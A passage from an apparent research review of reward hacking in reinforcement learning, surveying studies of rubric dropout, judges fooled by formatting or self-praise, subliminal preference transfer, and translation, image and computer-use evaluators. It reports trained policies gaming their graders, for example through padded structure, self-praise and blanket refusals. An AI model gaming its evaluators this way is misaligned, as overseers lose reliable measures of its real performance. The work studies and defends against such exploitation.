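Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as adding a summary to look well organized, is rewarded only on the steps where that criterion remains, while an answer that is better in many respects is rewarded on nearly every step.

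The table gives Claude's scores. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Test and policy size | Peak, full rubric | Late average, full rubric | Late average, about half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| ResearchQA, 8B | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
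| ResearchQA, 4B | 63.2% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 50.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline in most cases but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the largest policy lost 16.4 points after its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric.

I would treat the medical gains with caution. The largest was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter policy, but a repeat of the dropout run scored 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is larger, but it comes from a single run. In all six settings, dropping groups of similar criteria together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria one by one. This makes sense, because when a criterion is dropped alone, a near-copy of it would still reward the same trick.

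In every row of the table, stopping at the peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout. The peak is the highest of about 30 measurements, so luck probably inflates it slightly, but on ResearchQA the differences are 10 points or more. If a developer has a reliable held-out judge, its main use may be to show when to stop training.

### New questions, same judge

Testing a policy on new questions does not help if the same judge grades the answers. Jinyan Su described such a case in *When the Judge Gets Played* (April 2026). Su trained four models with four mixtures of rewards. In some mixtures, GPT-4o compared the policy's answers to factual questions with a reference answer. GPT-4o also graded the answers to the test questions, which came from SimpleQA, a set not used in training.

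In one of the 16 runs, a Qwen3-4B policy's test accuracy jumped from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps, beginning around step 400. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the policy's answers, but only 6.7% of the 150 contained the reference answer. The untrained model's figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. The policy had learned to write long answers with headings, bullet points and a section of supposed context, but had learned nothing about the subject.

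GPT-4o's acceptance rate on the same answers stayed between 32% and 34% over five repeated gradings, so random variation in the judge does not explain the result. GPT-4o also had the correct answer to compare against, so a reference answer does not always protect a judge from persuasive formatting.

To test whether formatting alone was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to other models' answers without changing their content. The acceptance rate for the untrained model rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This suggests a general bias towards structured answers, but GPT-4o may also have corrected some of them. Checking how many rewritten answers contained the reference answer would have tested for this.

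Su then replaced the long grading instructions with five lines that asked only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and has not seen the problem in many later runs. The shorter instructions may have fixed it, but the failure was already rare. If the policy hacks the judge in one run in 16, the chance of seeing no hacking in 16 further runs is about 36%.

### What a held-out score can certify

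A held-out score that falls while the training score rises is good evidence that the policy is exploiting the training judge, unless the held-out judge's own bias grows with training. If both scores rise, either the policy is improving or it is fooling both judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) show in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the second possibility can be easy to miss. They biased a Qwen judge by adding a bonus for features such as self-praise, so that they could see exactly when a Qwen3-4B policy began to exploit this known bias.

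One policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards the same patterns. In the six runs where hacking occurred, it began at steps ranging from 68 to 478, so an early check can also miss the hacking.

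A different type of check may catch what another judge would miss. Searching for the reference answer was enough to expose Su's policy, and counting refusals would probably have exposed the Llama policy that fooled GPT-4.1.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric:

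self-internalization gap = average per-token log-probability without the rubric − average with it

The value is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four main runs, its correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them. Developers could therefore use it to decide when to stop training without running a panel. But it measures progress towards the rubric's criteria, so it would miss the same faults in the rubric as the panel did.

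A held-out judge also becomes less independent each time a developer acts on its scores. Using the scores to choose one checkpoint involves little optimization, but a developer who repeatedly adjusts the reward, data and instructions until the scores improve starts to optimize against the judge, even though no single training run does. Reading a sample of the policy's answers is a useful safeguard. Liu and colleagues discovered this way that their best-scoring policy was refusing to do what users asked.

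## Hidden preferences passed from a judge to a policy

Reading a policy's answers can expose reward hacking that is visible in the text, but some effects of a judge don't show there. In subliminal learning, a model acquires another model's trait from data that show no trace of it. This changes the preferences of the model being trained, whereas in self-preference and preference leakage, a judge overrates certain text. Subliminal learning depends heavily on how closely the two models are related, so a judge from another family might prevent it.

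### Traits hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They gave a model a favorite animal, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the animal. A second model fine-tuned on the lists came to prefer the same animal, but mainly when both models came from the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize Cloud and colleagues' explanation in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Because the two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's output moves its weights towards the other's under suitable conditions, whatever the output is about.

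Transfer between model families is usually weak or absent. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model told to love cats wrote a million number lists. After fine-tuning on them, another copy of the model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama model did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the transfer of a skill, counting letters. A model improved by 16.8 percentage points after training on unrelated text from a more skilled copy of itself. A Nemotron model with a teacher from another family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

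### Scores instead of text

In all these experiments, one model trains on text that another wrote. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on its own text and the judge supplies only scores. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a preference can pass through the scores alone:

1. The policy, either Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3-1.7B, writes eight lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.41. Lists that break the format or contain the animals' names get the lowest score in the group.
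2. The judge is another copy of the same model. A system prompt ("You love elephants") or fine-tuning gives it a favorite animal.
3. The judge's score for a list is the log-probability it assigns to that list.
4. GRPO makes the higher-scoring lists more likely, and the cycle repeats for 80 steps.
5. A paired run starts from the same weights and prompts, but its judge has another favorite animal, such as the tiger.

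The score is not a grade. It measures how predictable a list is to the judge, and no valid list is better than another.

Kim and Choi measured the policy's preference as the log-probability of one animal's name minus that of the other, averaged over 40 questions such as which animal it likes best. Transfer is half the difference between the two runs' changes in this preference. In one setting, the Llama policy's preference for sloths over lemurs fell by 0.59 with the sloth judge and by 0.77 with the lemur judge, averaged over eight pairs of runs. The fall was 0.18 smaller with the sloth judge, so transfer was +0.09. Without the lemur-judge runs for comparison, the policy trained with the sloth judge would have seemed to move against its judge's preference.

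### A small effect in 17 of 48 settings

Kim and Choi tested 48 settings, which combined two policies, two kinds of list, two ways of giving the judge a favorite and six pairs of animals. They excluded two settings because the policy wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, they found transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one in 20 such findings should be false. The policy shifted toward the judge's favorite in all 17, including six that used only numbers.

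The effect is small. Transfer averaged 0.035 in the cases where it was established, including one borderline case, so the ratio between the two names' probabilities differed by about 7% between paired runs. If one run left a policy equally likely to name either animal, the other would leave it at about 52% to 48%. When Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in 12 settings, the policy's choice of animal shifted in only two, and neither shift remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

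In two settings, the researchers replaced each score with the average of the two judges' scores to confirm that the judge's preference caused the transfer. Both runs in a pair then received the same reward. The policies moved about as far from their starting points as before, but the transfer disappeared.

The preference affects scores through features that have little to do with animals. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the name of their favorite animal. A judge's favorite also affected whether it preferred larger or smaller numbers, in a way unrelated to the animals' real sizes.

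### A judge from the other family

Kim and Choi then swapped the judges, so that a Qwen judge scored the Llama policy and a Llama judge scored the Qwen policy.

| | Judge from the policy's own model | Judge from the other family |
|---|---|---|
| Settings where the favorite animal affected the scores | 45 of 46 | 45 of 46 |
| Settings with established transfer | 17 | 0 |
| Average transfer | +0.0161 | +0.0021 |

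The 95% interval for the other family's average is −0.0010 to +0.0052. Its upper end is about a third of the same-model average, so the result does not exclude a weak transfer. In a direct comparison on the same runs, the same-model effect was larger by 0.0100 (0.0062 to 0.0138) when settings with more precise estimates got more weight. With equal weights, the difference was 0.0114, but the interval just included zero (−0.0004 to 0.0233).

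Too little training does not explain the lack of transfer. With system-prompted judges, the policies moved at least as far from their starting points as they did when their own model was the judge. With fine-tuned judges, they moved 0.6 to 1.2 times as far, depending on the setting.

### Why the preference did not arrive

A model uses many of the same weights to write lists and to answer questions about animals. Making a particular list more likely can therefore shift the policy's preference slightly, in a direction that depends on the list. For the first training step, Kim and Choi derive approximately

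transfer ∝ sum over lists of d × k

Here d is the extra score a list gets because the judge prefers elephants to tigers, and k is how much the policy's preference for elephants rises when that list becomes more likely. An example with invented numbers:

| List | k | d, judge from the policy's own model | d, judge from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 |
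| D | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Sum of d × k | | +6 | 0 |

Both judges express their preference equally strongly, but the second judge's extra scores fall on lists whose effects on the policy cancel out.

The measurements fit this account. The extra scores from the two families' judges were almost unrelated, with average correlations of 0.02 to 0.04. Each judge tended to favor lists that would have shifted its own model's preference, but the same lists affected the Llama and Qwen models in nearly unrelated ways.

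Invented words were a partial exception because judges from both families favored the letters in the animal's name. Kim and Choi estimate that this shared tendency would cause a transfer of only 0.003 to 0.005, too little to detect in a single setting. They found no similar tendency with numbers.

The formula describes only the first step of training. As training continues, the policy writes different lists and k changes. The formula correctly predicted the direction of transfer in only 55 of 102 pairs of runs when applied to whole runs with the starting values of k, which is about as good as guessing.

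### Larger judges and differently trained ones

Using a judge from the policy's model family was not enough for hidden preferences to transfer. Kim and Choi took eight settings where transfer had been established with the policy's own model as judge, and replaced that judge with the larger Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B. None of the 16 combinations produced established transfer. Average transfer fell from +0.041 to −0.007 with the larger judge from the policy's family and to +0.012 with the one from the other family.

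Luck probably inflates the 0.041, because the settings were chosen for their earlier success. Each combination also had only eight pairs of runs, while every established result in the main experiment had at least 16. Even so, the larger judge from the policy's own family showed no sign of passing on its preference more easily than the judge from the other family.

A judge's training data can matter as much as its model family, since even a judge built from the same model as the policy can fail to pass on its preference. In three settings, Kim and Choi fine-tuned new judges on comparisons that mentioned both animals in the same words and reversed only which one was preferred. The judges learned the preference, but average transfer was −0.017, compared with about +0.023 for the original judges on the same runs.

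### Rude and harsh judges

A preference for a favorite animal is harmless, so Kim and Choi also tested judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, paired with judges that preferred polite, gentle or neutral ones. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the 12 settings had 40 pairs of runs.

After 80 steps, transfer was established in six settings, but in two of them the policy had moved away from the judge's preference. The strongest case was a Qwen policy whose judge preferred harsh answers. Its average shift was 0.95 times the standard deviation between pairs of runs, so it was fairly consistent but not necessarily large. The researchers also used each policy's probabilities to work out how it would describe its own manner in multiple-choice questions. These choices moved towards the judge's preference by at most one percentage point.

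All of these judges came from the same model as the policy. No experiment has tested whether a judge from another family would block rudeness or harshness as it blocked animal preferences.

### Why this is not protection against reward hacking

Kim and Choi provide direct evidence that a judge from another model family can prevent an effect that a same-model judge has on a policy. But that effect is an unintended result of training, and reward hacking works differently. To exploit a judge, a policy only has to write text that the judge overrates, whether or not the policy's own weights link that text to anything else.

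Their policies learned readily from the other family's scores. With system-prompted judges, the reward kept rising as the policies moved further from their starting points. A policy that can raise an unrelated judge's score could also learn to exploit that judge's grading errors, as the Qwen policies did with Wang's Llama judges.

Most judges also give a grade or a verdict, which carries less information than the log-probability of a whole list. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, using Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge. The judge chose the preferred and rejected number lists for training one policy with DPO, and a second policy trained on the same pairs with the choices reversed.

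When the judge's choices came from log-probabilities, the first policy preferred the judge's animal more strongly than the second on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas. When a system-prompted judge had to name the list it preferred, the figures were 0%, 12% and 34%, so the preference did not transfer in the intended direction. A judge with fine-tuned preferences gave mixed results. Ordinary training with written verdicts may involve less hidden transfer for a judge from a different model family to block.

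### Preferences that do cross between families

Some kinds of training pass preferences between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues had a student model continue ordinary text and trained it on the probabilities that a teacher that preferred bears gave to every possible next token. The student picked up the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Many of these pairs were different sizes of Pythia, but the preference also passed between Pythia and OLMo models. In 13 pairs, the student picked up the preference more strongly from the different model than from a teacher built on its own base model.

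This teacher gives the student far more information than a judge's single score, including the probability it assigns to the word "bear" at each point. In a related test, removing animal names from the comparison eliminated almost all transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Kim and Choi's judges could not pass on a preference this way, because the policy never received their probabilities for animal names.

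Ordinary preference data can also carry a trait across model families. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a small OLMo model selected the answer pairs from an existing dataset for which a system prompt asking for extreme sycophancy most increased the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO on these pairs made models from several other families, including Llama and Qwen, more sycophantic. Unlike lists of numbers, the answers had a meaning that all the models could learn from. Many reward hacks also consist of ordinary language, such as false assurances or invented rules, so a difference in family is unlikely to stop them as it stopped the animal preferences.

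Using an evaluator from a different model family can also bring in new biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while models built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships.

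The researchers then trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference data. The gap between them narrowed, but closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. A developer who replaces a Gemma reward model with a Llama one may therefore replace one preference with another, and a policy could learn the new preference directly from the reward model's scores on ordinary answers.

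## Other metrics in translation, image generation and computer use

Evaluators from different model families are still language models trained on similar text. In translation, image generation and computer use, the evaluator can differ more from the policy, because it can be a count of matching words, an object detector or a program that inspects a computer's files.

### Choosing translations with a metric

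Translation researchers usually grade a machine's output by comparing it with a human translation of the same sentence, called the reference. BLEU counts matching words and phrases, and chrF counts matching strings of characters. Newer metrics such as COMET and BLEURT are neural networks that estimate the rating a person would give. They agree with human ratings better than word overlap does, so *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) used them to choose translations as well as to grade them.

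The method is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The policy generates a pool of candidate translations, and the metric scores each candidate using every other candidate in turn as the reference. The method returns the candidate with the highest average score. Suppose A and B score 80 against each other, A and C score 70, and B and C score 60. The averages are 75 for A, 70 for B and 65 for C, so the method returns A. Like best-of-n, this search tends to pick translations that the metric overrates.

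*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores with human ratings for translations chosen using a metric. The metric used to choose the translations overestimated their quality, and so did other neural metrics. People rated translations chosen using an ensemble of metrics higher than those chosen using a single metric. All the candidates came from one model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and only one person rated each translation.

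*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) shows which metric scores improve. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter translation model called Tower-v2, wrote 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence. The first row of the table is for ordinary output, produced without any metric.

| Metric that chose the translation | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
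|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

Choosing translations with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered BLEU by 4.25. The score from CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation, also rose. Neither CometKiwi nor BLEU is necessarily right about whether the translations improved. BLEU, for instance, gives lower scores to good translations that are worded differently from the reference.

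Language-model judges behaved much like the neural metrics. On Chinese-to-English translation, choosing translations with a judge called Prometheus 2 raised that judge's own average score from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

### Does a different metric give a better check?

One entry in the WMT24 translation competition, a version of Tower-v2, used COMET to choose its translations. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not.

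Pombal and colleagues tested how well each metric matched human rankings of this entry against its rivals. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, is highest when a metric ranks two systems in the same order as people do, with similar statistical confidence.

| Metric used for the check | All rivals | Strongest rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, which had chosen the translations | 0.828 | 0.678 |
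| MetricX, another neural metric | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| Ensemble of four metrics without COMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |

No single alternative did better than COMET, even though COMET was the metric with a known reason for bias. The metric least like COMET, chrF, did far worse. It didn't share COMET's particular errors, but it was too inaccurate for that to help. The ensemble didn't help either, although Kovacs and colleagues had found ensembles useful for choosing translations.

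Pombal and colleagues then tried to correct COMET instead of replacing it. They trained a model to predict COMET's score from other metrics' scores, using translations that were not selected with COMET, and used the prediction in place of COMET's actual score. Accuracy against the strongest rivals rose from 0.678 to 0.685. Accuracy against all rivals barely changed, but it reached 0.851 with a different set of metrics as inputs.

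Metrics distort the results less when they only select training data. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 80,000 translation examples out of 10 million, chosen at random or by one of three neural metrics. On each of these metrics, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest. But compared with random data, CometKiwi's selection raised BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16 and improved the score on every other metric. The improvement over random data was therefore probably real, though the scores don't show which metric selected best.

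Both translation studies compare metrics related to the one used to choose translations with metrics unrelated to it. Neither study tests whether a metric built from the same model as the policy is easier to exploit.

### Training on one image metric and testing on others

Image generation has several kinds of evaluator. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro image models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on three of them:

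- HPS, a model fine-tuned from the image-and-text encoder CLIP to predict which picture people prefer
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt.

Training ran for about 3,000 steps per reward, with the other metrics tracked throughout. Training on HPS raised the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM had roughly the opposite effect. The metrics PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward.

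What a metric measures seems to have mattered more than how it was built. PickScore, like HPS, is a version of CLIP trained on human preferences, but it did not reliably rise when the policy trained on HPS. Grounding DINO and ORM are very different models, but training the larger policy on Grounding DINO also raised the ORM score, since both reward recognizable objects.

GPT-4o, which supplied no reward, then graded pictures for the WISE benchmark. The overall WISE score weights agreement with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetic quality at 10%.

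| Reward | Overall, 1B policy | Overall, 7B policy | Realism, 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.278 | 0.469 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.451 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.469 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.485 | 0.580 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.516 | 0.570 |
| Four rewards, including all three above | 0.392 | 0.516 | 0.593 |

For the larger policy, none of the gain on HPS carried over to GPT-4o's overall score, and almost none of the gain on Grounding DINO did. Combining the two rewards raised that score by 0.048, a substantial improvement, probably because a picture had to satisfy two different criteria at once.

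Combining the rewards still left a weakness that they all shared. Under every reward, the policies drew duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one with such faults and one without. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs, which is close to chance. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs and scored the clean one higher in 46 of the other 59, so it mostly missed the faults rather than rewarding them.

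To reduce these faults, they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts and used its probability of answering "no" as an additional reward. This reward was higher for the clean picture in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS and Grounding DINO raised the larger policy's realism from 0.570 to 0.647, while aesthetic quality fell from 0.676 to 0.588. People labeled the picture pairs, but GPT-4o provided the realism scores, so faults that GPT-4o also fails to detect would not have lowered those scores.

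### Held-out checks on image models

Most other image studies include a held-out check but don't compare similar and dissimilar evaluators. In *FAIL* (2026), optimizing a policy directly against HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, raised its HPSv3 score but significantly lowered its results on two benchmarks, UniGen and DPG. Adding a second evaluator that kept learning to distinguish the policy's pictures from the training examples reduced the decline. The adaptive critic in debate training has a similar advantage over an evaluator with fixed weights.

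*Reward Score Matching* (2026) treats a rise in CLIPScore, a metric that was not part of the reward, as evidence that a policy's gains did not come from reward hacking. As with held-out judges of text, a rise is weaker evidence against reward hacking than a fall would be for it.

*Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained some image models on GenEval2, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, and others on GenEval2 combined with CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2. The paper's summary of final results uses the same four metrics, some on new prompts, so it doesn't evaluate the combined runs on any metric they weren't trained on.

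There are also ways to limit exploitation without changing the evaluator. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) repaired a mechanism in GRPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. At similar training scores, its policies had higher gold scores than those trained without the repair. In one run without the repair, where the policy was rewarded for rendering text correctly, writing gradually filled more of the picture until the rest of the scene was lost.

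### Simple rules as rewards for vision-language models

A rule that counts keywords has almost nothing in common with the model it scores, so it can't share the model's standard for what sounds plausible. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference gives little protection. The policies were Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, which received a picture and a question and had to answer harmless requests but refuse risky ones. The gold evaluator was a model from the same family with 235 billion parameters.

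The researchers compared three rule-based rewards. The first scored only whether the policy refused. The second also counted words shared with a reference answer. The third added points for mentioning items on a list of the picture's contents and subtracted points for unsupported words. The table shows the share of responses that the gold evaluator classed as reward hacking on clearly harmless or clearly risky requests.

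| Policy size | Refusal only | With reference answer | With reference answer and picture contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The point values of the first reward explain much of its failure. Refusing earned 3 points on a risky request and lost 1.5 on a harmless one, and answering earned the opposite amounts. If a policy cannot tell the two apart and a share p of requests is risky, then on average

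refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5

and answering earns 1.5 − 4.5p. Refusing therefore pays better whenever p is above one third. In the training set, 234 of the 649 requests were risky, or 36%, so a policy that ignored the pictures and refused everything would earn more than one that answered everything.

Adding the reference answer reduced hacking at every size. Adding the list of picture contents increased it again, because a policy could earn points by naming objects without using them in its answer. Each increase is small for a test of 320 requests (2.2 points is about seven responses), but hacking rose in all four comparisons.

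Yao and colleagues then had the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model judge whether a response was grounded in the picture, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps if the evaluator checking it is reliable. That is plausible, but this experiment used questions about charts instead of safety requests, so both the task and the evaluator changed. The judge was also their gold evaluator, so the gold evaluator was no longer held out.

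These experiments did not use a reward model or judge from a different family than the policy. However, the large Qwen judge, which is from the same family as the policy, apparently worked better as a reward than a keyword rule unrelated to the policy.

### Judges of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots, then clicks and types. Benchmarks usually use a hand-written program to check whether it succeeded, for instance by reading a saved file. These programs take a lot of work to write and stop working when an application changes, so developers would like to use judges instead.

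Wan, Zhang and colleagues (*SeekJudge*, 2026) trained two policies, Qwen3-VL-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on tasks in a web browser, a presentation program and an operating system. They took the reward either from rules or from one of three judges. For the Qwen policy, they recorded both the judge's verdict and the rules' verdict on every training attempt. The table averages results across the three kinds of task.

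| Source of reward | Rise in success according to that source | Rise according to the rules | Unconfirmed rise | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points | 25.6% |

The rules confirmed only a sixth of the improvement that CUAJudge reported. OS-Themis was exploited least, with the smallest unconfirmed rise, but the policy trained with it did about as badly on the test tasks as the one trained with CUAJudge. OS-Themis passed fewer attempts than the rules did both before and after training.

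The most successful judge, SeekJudge, came from the policy's own model family. It is a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, although it learned from examples produced by DeepSeek and Gemini models. Wan and colleagues do not state which models CUAJudge and OS-Themis ran on during training, so the experiment cannot show whether sharing a model family with the policy made a difference.

SeekJudge also had advantages unrelated to its model family. It gave graded scores, including scores for individual steps, while the other two judges could only pass or fail an attempt. The researchers had also calibrated it on about 1,000 attempts labeled by the same rules that later served as the check, which probably reduced its disagreement with those rules. In one setting, they trained the UI-TARS policy with an uncalibrated SeekJudge, and test success was 36.5%, compared with 38.8% with calibration and 30.4% with the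 rules as the reward. Calibration was not essential for training a good policy, but they did not report the unconfirmed rise for the uncalibrated run.

Part of the difference may be that CUAJudge looks at many screenshots at once. In a separate test with Qwen3-VL-8B as its underlying model, Wan and colleagues always included the screenshot that settled the question. When they added others from the same attempt, the share of accepted attempts that had really succeeded fell from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not have this effect. A policy could perhaps exploit this by taking extra steps, but the researchers did not test this.

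The rules also make mistakes. On about 1,000 attempts from another benchmark, the rules and a judge based on GPT-5.5 gave different verdicts in 71 cases. A person who did not know which verdict came from which agreed with the judge in 48 of them. An error rate of about 5% of all attempts could explain SeekJudge's unconfirmed 4.2 points, but hardly CUAJudge's 25.0.

### A judge that never sees the picture

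Changing the medium an evaluator judges might protect it from reward hacking in a way that changing its model family does not. Over-saturated colors cannot directly influence a judge that reads only a text description of a picture. But the description might also leave out real faults, such as a warped racket or an extra limb, and the judge would then miss them.

No published experiment appears to have tested this as a defense against reward hacking. The closest is *CapRL* (2025), which trains a policy to describe pictures. A text-only language model reads the description and answers multiple-choice questions about the picture, such as the color of a frisbee, and the share of correct answers is the reward. *CapRL++* (2026) compared a later version of this reward with judges that received the picture and graded the description. One of these judges, a 3-billion-parameter model based on Qwen,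 gave higher scores to very short descriptions, so the policy's descriptions got worse during training.

The text-only evaluator also had the advantage of questions with known answers. The comparison therefore changed the type of reward as well as the medium, and the better result may come from having known answers. The policy and the text-only model were both from the Qwen2.5 generation, so the approach did not depend on using a different model family.

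SeekJudge also divides judging between two parts of the system. One describes each step in text, and the other reaches the verdict from those descriptions, asking about single screenshots when it needs more detail. The researchers did not train a policy against a version of SeekJudge that saw all the screenshots directly. Training against both versions, with the same model and instructions in each, would show whether working from text instead of screenshots itself makes a judge harder to exploit.

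## When the reward model starts from a different checkpoint than the policy

The strongest evidence that a difference between evaluator and policy does harm comes from reward models that closely resemble the policy, with the same size, tokenizer and pretraining but different fine-tuning. A text-only evaluator differs from an image policy far more, about as much as an evaluator can.

### Knowing what the policy knows

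Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that the two would share knowledge, but *Llama 2* reports no comparison with one started from a different model. Meta also matched the reward models' training data to the chat model by collecting human comparisons of the latest chat models' answers before each new round of training, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the answers change. On Meta's own helpfulness test, its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and GPT-4 58.6%. The shared checkpoint, the matched data or both could explain that lead.

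Knowledge shared between the reward model and the policy should matter most when the right answer depends on what the policy knows. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) trains models to answer questions they know and admit uncertainty about the rest, so whether "I don't know" is a good answer depends on the model. A reward model built on the same base as the policy quickly learned which response to prefer, perhaps by drawing on the base model's knowledge. After PPO, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, rose by 0.8 to 5.4 points for three policies and fell by 0.6 for a fourth. It is unclear whether the shared base was necessary, because the experiment did not include a reward model from another base for comparison.

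### Good at choosing, poor at teaching

Malik and colleagues provided that kind of comparison in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

They first tested how well the benchmark predicts best-of-n results. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on example answers. It generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected.

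They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. DPO on the preference data used for many of the reward models raised this to 60.3. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below cover different sets of tests, so their values can't be compared across columns.

| Reward model's starting checkpoint | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
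|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (nine reward models) | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

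The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version, had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, but they gave the worst PPO results in the table. One of them improved the policy by only 0.4 points, hardly more than a reward model that Malik and colleagues had deliberately made worse by flipping preferences in its training data (54.2). Across the 14 reward models in the table, benchmark score and PPO result correlated at about −0.7.

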